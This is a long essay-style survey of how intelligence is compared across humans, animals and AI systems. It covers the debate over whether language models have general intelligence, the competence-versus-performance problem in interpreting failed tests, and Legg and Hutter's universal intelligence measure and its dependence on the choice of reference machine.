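The zero for memory storage is debatable. Models can keep track of past work by rereading a long record of it or searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that hide the lack of a real memory. They have practical reasons for this view, since rereading long records takes a lot of computing and fails on work that lasts weeks. But people also rely on diaries and notebooks. If a system with good notes did everything that a person with a good memory does, marking it down would penalise it for not remembering the way people do.

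The choice of abilities is not neutral either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities in the underlying theory of human intelligence, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out these three because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs, but they keep hearing, rhythm and skill with a computer mouse. Helen Keller, whom Binet considered very intelligent, would have lost the 20% for seeing and hearing. Most sighted and hearing people would also fall short of full marks, which require mastery of every tested ability, more than a college degree implies.

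A precise human standard has an advantage over a vague one because a claim to meet it can be proved wrong. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with stating exactly whom the machine has to match, and finds that the systems of 2025 did not meet it. It also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether a system must act on its own or only perform well when prompted.

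### The 2026 dispute over embodiment

A few months later, four researchers at the University of California San Diego applied a looser human standard and reached the opposite verdict. In a Comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that language models already have general intelligence, using a common informal definition of it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. As Johnson describes the argument, they graded the evidence in tiers. The lowest was ordinary conversation. The next included gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems, and they judged that models had reached it. They did not require the top tier, revolutionary discoveries, because few humans would qualify.

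Chen and colleagues also answered the objection that a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent. They called this objection an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They argued that people would regard an alien that communicated by radio, or a brain kept alive in a vat, as intelligent. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

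Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues had also relied on humans, by defining general intelligence through what humans can do. Humans can control a body, so a disembodied alien might be intelligent and still lack general intelligence by this definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that motor control is not a cognitive task. But Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, points out that they never explain "cognitive", and that their definition is circular if the word means "requiring intelligence". Hendrycks and colleagues had also excluded movement, but they presented this as a choice about what to measure and did not call other choices biased.

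Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, defended a version of the objection that does not mention humans. On this view, general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. Conner considered the charge of anthropocentrism unfair because many critics of AI readily call molluscs intelligent, and an octopus has nothing like a human body. Hawking, moreover, did have a body and pursued his own goals. This argument is better than the one Chen and colleagues answered, but adapting to feedback does not clearly require a body. A program that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again also adapts to feedback from its software environment.

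The evidence for a connection between bodies and thinking is mostly about people. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports several lines of evidence for the view that human concepts are grounded in perception and movement, but concludes that the evidence does not establish the stronger claim that a system without a body cannot have general intelligence. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, count embodiment among the essential ingredients of the greatest human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories. Even if the people who produced these works needed bodies to do so, a machine might produce similar work in another way.

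Philosophers who commented on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) disagreed about why models mislabel drawings. When asked to draw a possum with labelled body parts, models drew a good possum but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. One commenter blamed the lack of experience in the physical world. Another attributed the failure to developers adding vision to models first trained on text, and expected better training to fix it within a few years. Either explanation fits the failure, so it does not show whether a body is necessary.

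Other critics objected to the comparison of outputs itself. Maudlin argued that it is not biased to want more evidence from a machine than from a person. People infer that others are intelligent partly because those others are built like them, just as a shopper can trust a quick look at an apple until convincing fakes go on sale. That is a good reason to examine machines more closely, but it does not establish what further evidence would be enough.

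In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that humans built language models and know that these models work by predicting the next piece of text, which is enough to explain their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. On this view, AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot explain. No machine could pass this test, since all of a machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism. A complete account of the brain in terms of nerve cells would also explain human behaviour, without showing that people lack intelligence.

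The philosopher P. D. Magnus argued in *Turing cycles* (2026) that the question of whether machines have human-level intelligence is flawed. Such intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", in Magnus's view, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This describes the disagreement fairly well, since Chen and colleagues looked for breadth and expert-level results and found both, while Hendrycks and colleagues required every ability on a list and found gaps.

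### When a human standard answers the question

Some questions are about how machines compare with people. A bank worried about chatbots impersonating its customers needs to know whether they can fool its staff, so an imitation game with ordinary employees as judges is the right experiment, whatever it shows about intelligence. A website that wants only human visitors is right to use puzzles that people can solve and programs cannot.

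A machine that will take over a clerk's job also has to meet a human standard, but an employer could learn little from its IQ, because IQ predicts job performance through correlations found among people. A profile of abilities is more useful. Users can see from GPT-5's zero for memory storage that it may forget next week what it learned today, which they couldn't see from its total score of 57%.

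A human standard is least informative about machines that have already met it. One machine may answer every question on an IQ test, and another may do so and also solve problems that no person can, yet both get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues' mathematics questions stop at calculus, so GPT-5 already had full marks on them, and a later model could be far better at mathematics without scoring higher. Measuring how far or how fast machines have moved beyond people requires a scale that extends past human ability.

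## When a failed test does not show a missing ability

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, but it is disputed whether the model lacks this ability or has it and the test could not bring it out. Psychologists faced the same problem much earlier with infants and animals, who cannot explain what went wrong.

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. The psychologist Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to minds in general in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. People who know English well still make slips of the tongue. Most of them also get lost in "the letter the clerk the manager hired lost turned up" because it overloads working memory, even though they know every rule it follows. Someone who speaks only English will also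 fail to follow a sentence in Mandarin, but because they lack the knowledge.

Millière and Rathkopf define a machine's performance as how closely its behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and its competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions can be used without deciding whether a machine knows anything. However, competence then depends heavily on what counts as "ideal conditions", and much of the disagreement in this field is about which conditions an examiner may fairly improve.

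### From failing a test to lacking an ability

The usual inference from a failure has two premises:

1. Any system with the ability passes the test.
2. This system failed the test.

A failed test would show that a system lacks an ability if every system with the ability passed, but that is hardly ever true. A system passes if it has the ability and can also perceive the problem, work out what the examiner wants, care about the reward and give its answer in the required form. These other conditions are called auxiliary factors. A failure shows only that the ability or at least one auxiliary factor was missing, so blaming the ability requires evidence that all the auxiliary factors were in place.

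A failure still counts for something. How much depends on how often a system with the ability would fail anyway:

odds after = odds before × P(fail | has the ability) / P(fail | lacks the ability)

Suppose the odds that an animal has an ability start even, and that an animal without it always fails the test. If the apparatus causes one in a hundred animals with the ability to fail, a failure lowers the odds to 1 to 100. If it causes half of them to fail, a failure lowers the odds only to 1 to 2, which leaves one chance in three that the animal has the ability.

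Babies who drop their favourite toys without any sign of concern may know that things fall but have poor control of their hands. Firestone describes a test of this knowledge that requires infants only to look. Psychologists showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating one, as if it surprised them.

The opposite error is to conclude from a passed test that the system has the ability, and often that it has it in the way people do. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, trained a neural network to tell whether an image contained a closed outline or one with a gap, among stray lines. The network was right 99.95% of the time and people about 88%. But when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, the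 network did little better than guessing, while people scored about 91% with white lines in place of black. This suggests that the network did not trace the outline as people do.

A second network, which could use only small patches of the image, still reached nearly 90% accuracy. The stray lines in the training images were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end was enough to identify an open outline without tracing it. The first network probably did not rely on this clue, since it also handled images that lacked it. Funke and colleagues add that the failures on altered images do not prove that the network lacked the concept of a closed outline.

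### Elephants, pigeons and self-control

Elephants have large brains and use tools, yet they had previously done badly at problems that call for a sudden solution without trial and error. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington: Ambika, aged 61, Shanthi, 33, and Shanthi's son Kandula, 7. The researchers first put fruit out of reach behind bars and supplied bamboo sticks. The elephants scratched themselves and pried at doors with the sticks, but never used them to reach for the fruit.

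The researchers then hung fruit from a cable in the yard, just too high for a trunk, and left sticks and something to stand on a few metres away. The two females had an aluminium tub, and Kandula had a plastic cube that he had played with before. In 28 sessions the females used neither the tub nor the sticks. Kandula made no progress for six sessions. In the seventh he left the fruit, came back a minute later, rolled the cube under it, stood on the cube with his front feet and took the fruit. The next day he used the cube nine times, once to reach blossoms on a tree at the edge of the yard. When the researchers hid the cube in a passage, he found it, and when they replaced it with a tractor tyre, he stood on that in three sessions out of four.

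Foerder and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to how elephants use their trunks. Test designers had treated the trunk as an arm, but an elephant looking for food also smells and feels with the tip. Holding a stick curls the tip backwards and may close it, so the animal loses track of the food while reaching for it. Standing on a cube brings the open tip closer to the food.

Kandula's success alone refutes the claim that elephants cannot solve such problems. It supports the trunk explanation less strongly, because a stick and a cube differ in many ways and the females ignored a tub that would have left their trunks free. Shanthi's failure in the yard does not show that she never had the ability, because as an adolescent she had several times moved objects and stood on them to reach things. She may have lost the ability, or lost interest.

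In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail took this reasoning much further, arguing that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrate species. If one species solves a problem and another does not, the reason may be eyesight, hunger, the movement required or the appeal of the reward. Macphail called these "contextual variables", a term M. E. Bitterman had introduced in 1965 when discussing the poor results of fish. In the study of language models, they are called auxiliary factors.

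Macphail's idea has had some successes. In one common test, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and gets a reward for choosing the matching shape out of two. An animal that has learned to "choose the same one" should quickly do well with shapes and colours it has never seen. Monkeys did, but pigeons at first mostly did not. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reports that pigeons tend to learn each display as a single picture. They did as well as monkeys with new stimuli once researchers made them peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared and trained them on three stimuli instead of two. Two stimuli give only 4 possible displays, which a bird can memorise one by one, while three give 12 (three samples, two wrong choices for each, and the correct choice on either side).

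Pigeons needed the 20 pecks and the third stimulus, whereas monkeys needed only one press and two stimuli. Colombo and Scarf conclude that species differ mainly in how much an experimenter has to arrange for them. That seems a fair reading of the pigeon results, but the two researchers concede more than Macphail would have liked, because nobody makes such arrangements for pigeons outside a laboratory. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, reject his hypothesis outright, arguing from studies of birds that intelligence does vary between species. *Arthropod Intelligence?* mentions a sorting task that primates, but not pigeons, learn faster when they need to attend to only one feature.

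*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a 2014 study in which Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 567 animals from 36 species the same two puzzles. In the first, food always appeared in the same place until the last trial, when the animal watched it move. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the second, the animal learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder for food and was then given a transparent one. Reaching straight for the food and hitting the cylinder wall counted as an error. Absolute brain size best predicted a species' success. Among primates, a varied diet also predicted success, but social group size did not.

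The same apparatus is not equally fair to every species. Firestone notes that researchers readily accept this about rewards. They give rats water, children stickers and adults money, because giving them all dollars would be equal treatment but make no sense. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it accommodates each subject's constraints, so that success does not depend on them. The cylinder task requires reaching around an obstacle that some animals can hardly see and others would approach with a beak. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* questions whether the task is fair to parrots, which are among the best animals at a harder task, giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

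The finding about brain size has also become narrower. MacLean's sample contained few birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three species match great apes on the cylinder task with far smaller brains. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that brain size still predicts success within birds, so the relation may hold within a group of related animals but not between groups.

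*Self-control has a social role in primates* argues that only monkeys and apes have self-control, because no other group beat chance in the data on moving food. But the comparison had only three values for birds and one for rodents. With so few values, a group could have the ability and still not produce a statistically clear result.

### Whether animals have a general factor

A single failed test would be better evidence of an animal's overall intelligence if animals that did well on one test also tended to do well on others, as Spearman found among schoolboys. *The evolution of general intelligence*, a review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), reports that when mice take several tests, such as mazes, telling smells apart and learning to avoid danger, one factor usually explains 30 to 40% of the variation in scores, compared with about 40% in people. Even at 40%, about 60% of the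 variation in a typical task comes from something else, so one bad result is a poor guide to the general factor.

Auxiliary factors could also create a general factor where there is no general ability. Timid mice that freeze in any strange apparatus will do badly on every test, so scores will correlate across tests because of timidity. Several teams checked for this by measuring anxiety, stress, strength and running speed. The general factor mostly did not correlate with these, but it did correlate with working memory and success at new reasoning tasks. This is decent evidence for something like general intelligence in mice, though one study of 60 mice found no clear general factor when control tasks were included in the analysis.

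The evidence for a general factor in great apes is mixed. Researchers gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children the same tests of physical and social understanding and found no general factor in either group. A general factor is one of the most repeated findings about humans, so its absence here could be due to the tests, or to the children's age, as much as to anything about chimpanzees. Another team later gave 13 of the 16 tests to 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor. The results were stable when the team retested 86 of them two years later.

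More recently, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reported a similar pattern. It is still unclear what the factor is. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes two criticisms, that the estimate changes with the mix of tasks and that one simple mechanism, such as learning by association, could explain performance on all the tasks. Buskell and Halina, in *Domains of generality*, object that Burkart and colleagues use "general intelligence" in several senses that are not equivalent. Like Spearman's *g*, a factor found within one species cannot show that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a mouse.

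### Two ways to underrate a language model

Millière and Rathkopf bring the same caution to language models. They observe that researchers who study humans use the distinction between performance and competence both to question successes and to excuse failures, while those who study language models use it almost only to question successes. The motive is reasonable, since people are quick to see human qualities in a chatbot. But they argue that one bias does not correct another, and they describe two forms of anthropocentric bias.

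They call the first "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing. Their clearest case is a grammar test in which Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and told them to reply with 1 or 2. Hu and Frank also checked whether the models gave the correct sentence the higher probability, which requires no question because a language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. The models often did better on this second test. Judging a sentence and reporting the answer as a number is a separate skill from following the rules of grammar, just as a small child can say "she has" correctly but not understand a question about verbs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model cannot answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the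 required format but may show the ability in its probabilities.

Besides test format, Millière and Rathkopf's auxiliary factors include limits on how much computing a model may do before it answers, and interference between processes inside it. In one experiment, a small network learned a general method for clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering until further training removed them.

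The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is refusing to credit a machine with an ability because it does the task differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a program that adds by a general method no human uses. Another program might instead store the answer to every sum of two numbers below 1,000 in a table of a million entries. Both programs would get every three-digit sum right, but only the first could add four-digit numbers, because the table has no entries for them. Millière and Rathkopf therefore credit only the first program with the ability to add. Requiring the human method, or worse, a brain, would make it impossible by definition for a machine to add, and no experiment could change that conclusion.

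This argument is persuasive for addition, where everyone agrees on the right answer for any pair of numbers. It needs more care when tests cover only a small part of an ability. The network that judged outlines used a different method from humans, which was a good reason to expect it to do badly on unfamiliar images, and it did. It is not chauvinistic to care about a system's mechanism if its difference from the human one predicts where the system will fail.

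A related double standard is that linguists tend to dismiss human grammatical mistakes as slips but expect near-perfect scores from a model, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out. Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. The remedy is to give people the same test and count their errors too.

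### Whether any failure can be excused

If every failed test might be due to something other than a missing ability, a defender of machines or pigeons never has to admit that an ability is missing. Macphail recognised this problem. He wrote that there was "no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables", which makes it hard to see how anyone could rule them all out. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is sympathetic to him, accepts that this may make his hypothesis impossible to disprove. A hypothesis that no result could count against would tell us little about animals.

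There is a similar dispute over letter puzzles, such as "If ABC turns into ABE, what does MNO turn into?" Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models did as well as the average person on such puzzles, or better. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models' scores fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which models of that time did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible and note that people have to keep count too, but can look back at the alphabet.

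Whether difficulty with counting excuses a model's failure depends on what the test was meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is auxiliary if it is conceptually separate from the ability and if the failure arises in parts of the system that do not explain its successes. Counting is conceptually separate from analogy, so it meets the first condition. A critic could answer that the ability in question is applying a familiar relation to unfamiliar material, and that a model that can do this only with the normal alphabet has learned the alphabet rather than how to draw analogies. Both explanations fit the drop in scores, so the drop does not show which is right.

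### Telling an excuse from a lack

Further tests can show whether a model lacks the ability or failed for another reason, provided that the other explanation predicts their results. If a model fails an analogy in a shuffled alphabet because of the counting involved, it should also fail to count in that alphabet when there is no analogy to solve, and it should solve the analogy when a program does the counting.

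| Test | Prediction if counting is the obstacle | Prediction if analogy is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy in a shuffled alphabet | fails | fails |
| Counting in a shuffled alphabet, no analogy | fails | passes |
| Analogy in a shuffled alphabet, with a program to count | passes | fails |

Both explanations predict the same result in the first row, which is the original experiment, but different results in the other two. Researchers should write the predictions down before running the tests, because otherwise a defender can respond to a failure in the third row by proposing another obstacle.

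Each new test should also change only one condition. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can repeat its internal processing a chosen number of times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks into jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing it favoured "jars", and after dozens it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. Only the amount of processing changed, so the first answer came from a limit on computing. OpenAI's rerun of the ARC-AGI-3 games with a different harness was less controlled because it changed two settings at once.

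A change to a test that helps a system show an ability must not supply that ability. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had not. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples might have explained the task or taught the grammar. A control could use examples of the same length and layout whose grammar is too simple to help. If the models still improved, it would be much more plausible that they had originally misunderstood the task.

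Sometimes it is easier to change the conditions for people. Image-recognition networks have confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle" or a "school bus", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "noise". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

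Repeated failures also address much of Macphail's worry. Nobody can rule out every auxiliary factor, but each failure on a fair test lowers the odds that the ability is there. Suppose the odds start even and a system with the ability would have a 70% chance of passing each improved test. After one failure, there is a 23% chance that the system has the ability. This falls to 8% after two failures and less than 3% after three. The calculation assumes that the improvements address different obstacles. If an animal sees badly, three new versions of a test that all require good eyesight provide almost no evidence about whether it has the ability.

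Firestone gives the chimpanzee Nim as an example of a lack that remained after such treatment. Chimpanzees who live with people do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to it, so researchers raised Nim among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar that lets a signer build new sentences. His failure to learn it was better evidence of a missing ability than his inability to speak.

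Firestone thought he had found a similar case among machines. Kim and colleagues had trained nine image-recognition networks to say whether two shapes were the same or different. People learned one such problem from about six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Poor eyesight, a restricted list of answers and an unfamiliar format could not explain the networks' failure. Ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. Kim and colleagues concluded that networks of this type, in which signals pass only forwards from layer to layer, are fundamentally unable to learn such relations efficiently.

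Funke and colleagues then trained a larger network of the same type, which had already learned to recognise everyday photographs. With 28,000 examples it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the set, including those about same and different. Its success showed that this type of network can have the ability, although the nine networks may well have lacked it, just as one young elephant's success had disproved a claim about elephants. People learned from six examples and the network from 28,000, which still looks like a large difference in learning speed. Funke and colleagues answer that the people had a lifetime of visual experience before they saw the first example.

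## Universal intelligence, a measure over all computable environments

People still chose the tasks for the pigeons that had to peck twenty times and the language models that got help with counting. Legg and Hutter tried to remove that choice by including every environment that a computer could simulate, and called the resulting score universal intelligence.

### Agents, environments and rewards

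An agent, written π, is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, written μ, sends the agent an observation and a reward, receives an action in response, and repeats the cycle. An agent's score depends only on how likely it is to take each action after each possible history, so what happens inside the agent has no effect.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in 18%, so a player who keeps count will switch to guessing two.

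The player can learn the goal from the rewards, so nobody has to explain it. Legg and Hutter rely on rewards, as animal trainers do, because an examiner cannot assume that a dog or a machine understands instructions.

An agent's success in an environment is V(μ, π), the total reward it can expect to collect. Which of two agents collects more can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To avoid picking a time limit, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time. One version of the coin game might pay half a dollar in the first round, a quarter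 in the second, and so on. With fair coins, V is then 0.5 for a player who always guesses one head and 0.25 for a player who always guesses two. The measure includes both this version and one that might pay nothing for the first thousand rounds, which would favour patient exploration.

### Why the environments need unequal weights

Combining V across environments into a single score requires giving each environment a weight. The weights cannot all be equal, even though that might seem fairest, because there are infinitely many computable environments and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite total.

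Equal weights would be useless even for a finite set of environments. Suppose an agent has seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and has to guess the next one. In one environment the next digit is 1, and in another, identical up to that point, it is 0. An agent that expects patterns to continue succeeds in the first, and an agent that expects them to break succeeds in the second, so with equal weights they tie. Every history has such a pair of continuations, so no agent beats another when all problems count equally. Computer scientists call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems.

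Bruce Edmonds argued in 2006 that these theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume all environments are weighted equally, while universal intelligence weights them unequally. The reply is correct, but it means that one agent can outscore another only because the environments it handles well count for more.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. IQ tests depend on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

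Good reasoning of this kind can still fail. In another of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Every "yes" wins the note until the thirteenth, when the stranger shoots anyone who says yes. Saying yes was the intelligent choice, though a player who had missed the pattern might have survived by saying no. The measure gives simple environments more weight, so it rewards reasoning that works on average.

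The measure weights environments by their complexity, not their difficulty. A complex environment can still be easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The preference for simplicity is not unique to humans, since a bird or a robot also benefits from relying on regularities in nature. But its justification depends on experience of a universe that has such regularities, so it is an assumption about which worlds are likely and cannot be derived from logic alone.

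### Measuring simplicity and adding up

To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short program can print a zero in a loop. The shortest program for a trillion random digits more or less has to list them. A program can also produce an environment μ, so the environment has a complexity, K(μ). Its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), the probability of writing its shortest program by flipping a coin for each bit, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

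Universal intelligence is the weighted sum of an agent's success in all the environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

For example, suppose there are only two environments, and their shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32.

| | V in the 3-bit environment | V in the 5-bit environment | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.066 |

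Agent A wins because it is good at the simpler environment. On a plain average, B would have won by 0.60 to 0.55.

The same arithmetic explains why Deep Blue scores so low. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to write down, chess would have a weight of about 1 in 10^301, and Deep Blue fails at nearly everything else. An agent that only remembers which action brought the most reward after each observation is useless at chess but scores higher, because it can exploit patterns in a huge number of simple environments.

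Legg and Hutter then give this simple learner more abilities. A longer memory lets it succeed where the reward comes from alternating between two actions. Looking two rounds ahead helps on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward every round, climbing gives none, and sliding down in the next round gives a large one. A climb and a slide together earn over five times as much as two rounds of rest, but an agent that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom. In such cases the measure ranks agents as most people would.

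AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter that no computer could run, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment consistent with its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language, so Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, compare machines modelled on two programming languages. On a machine modelled on Lisp, environments with a list-like structure would have short programs and large weights, because Lisp is built around lists. A machine modelled on Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

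In the toy case, suppose a different reference machine needs 5 bits for the environment that needed 3, and 3 bits for the one that needed 5. B now leads by 0.122 to 0.053, although neither agent has changed.

A result called the invariance theorem seems to limit the damage. Any universal machine can run an emulator of any other, so switching machines adds at most the length of the emulator to the shortest program. For two machines U and W,

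|K_U(x) − K_W(x)| ≤ c

where the constant *c* does not depend on the object *x*. If *x* has a complexity of a billion bits, an emulator of 1,000 bits hardly matters.

This doesn't help much here, because the measure puts complexity in an exponent. A difference of *c* bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^c, which is about 1,000 for 10 bits and about 10^30 for 100 bits. A constant also matters most for the simplest environments, which have the largest weights. In the toy case, changing the two complexities by at most 2 bits each was enough to reverse the ranking.

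Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Bill Hibbard argued in 2009 that the measure is biased without some restriction on the machine, and Legg and Veness call this perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of weights can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action. In their example, 99% of the weight goes to one environment, where starting with "left" brings no reward forever and starting with any other action brings the maximum reward forever. The other 1% is spread over all computable environments in the usual way. Every agent that starts with "left" then scores at most 0.01, and every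 other agent scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. Even AIXI, if built for a different reference machine, would score at most 0.01 if it happened to start with "left".

Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They call the resulting weights dogmatic, because the risk of losing all future reward keeps even AIXI following the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so.

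Leike and Hutter prove that, when the set includes all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If two agents ever choose differently after the same history, some environment rewards one choice for ever and punishes the other for ever. So the measure does not rank any two agents that behave differently without a reference machine, which sets the weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore makes the weights an explicit part of the definition and gives an agent a separate score for each choice of them.

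These results concern the worst case. Leike and Hutter regard the rigged machines as unnatural, and the proofs do not show that a machine chosen in good faith gives absurd rankings. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to give each machine a probability according to how easily other machines emulate it, and proved that no stable set of probabilities exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short emulators for each other, but this requires a trusted machine to start from. Requiring short emulators also gives little protection, since one of the rigged machines in the proofs needs only about 7 extra bits to emulate an ordinary one.

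### Whether human bias returns with the machine

Legg and Hutter describe their measure as "in no way anthropocentric". They argue that computation does not belong to any culture or species because all known general models of computation can compute the same things. These models do compute the same things, but the measure depends on program length, which varies from machine to machine.

People choose the reference machine, but whether it favours them depends on which machine they choose. One with built-in instructions for three-dimensional space, solid objects and faces would make worlds like ours short to describe, and so would favour people and other animals. With a very simple machine, small mathematical and logical problems have the shortest programs. Legg and Veness remark that these resemble the sequences and puzzles in some IQ tests, which a 960-line program could already do about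 as well as the average person. So if the simple machine is biased, it is probably biased against humans.

The simple machine is also hard to justify as the neutral choice. Legg and Veness think a complex machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge counts in proportion to how often an agent would meet it. That is a sensible aim for engineers, but bats, people and trading programs meet different challenges, so someone would have to decide whose world to model. That amounts to choosing the tasks, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

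Researchers also rely on human judgement when they check whether a machine ranks agents sensibly, because they can only compare the ranking with what they already believe about the agents. This reliance is weaker than building human abilities into the definition, because the checks can use agents whose ranking nobody would dispute, such as one that acts at random. François Chollet rejects the measure and openly ties his own to human abilities.

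### Other objections

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because the measure depends on the length of the shortest program for each environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can tell which programs will run forever. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition of intelligence need not be a test. They compare it to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed list of statistical checks, someone could write a regular sequence that passes all of them.

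This defence works for a definition, and approximations exist. Leonid Levin's complexity measure, Kt, adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits. Suppose a 10-bit program produces an object in 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program produces the same object in 8. Their totals are 10 + 10 = 20 and 15 + 3 = 18, so the object's Kt is at most 18. A computer can find the exact value, because the running-time term rules out programs that never halt.

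The measure also does not account for how much computation an agent uses. Leike and Hutter point out that a program can get arbitrarily close to the top score by looking up AIXI's first moves in a long enough table. Such a program learns nothing while it runs. Leaving out computation is consistent with Legg and Hutter's view that efficiency is not part of intelligence, though they add that the measure rewards learning from little data.

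Their position makes sense for judging what an agent can achieve, but it is less helpful for comparing real systems, which all have limited time and memory. Ben Goertzel proposed a variant in 2010 that divides an agent's success by the computing resources it uses. This can change the rankings, much as GPT-6 Astra beat people on moves but lost to them on cost.

Another objection is that the measure assumes rewards come from the environment, whereas in life they arise within the agent, as the pain of touching a hot stove arises in the person. But an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which Legg and Hutter liken to taking drugs. They think the most accurate picture would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world, but they include it in the environment for convenience.

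In practice, a low score can also mean that the subject did not care about the rewards or, as Legg and Hutter note, had not worked out what the task was.

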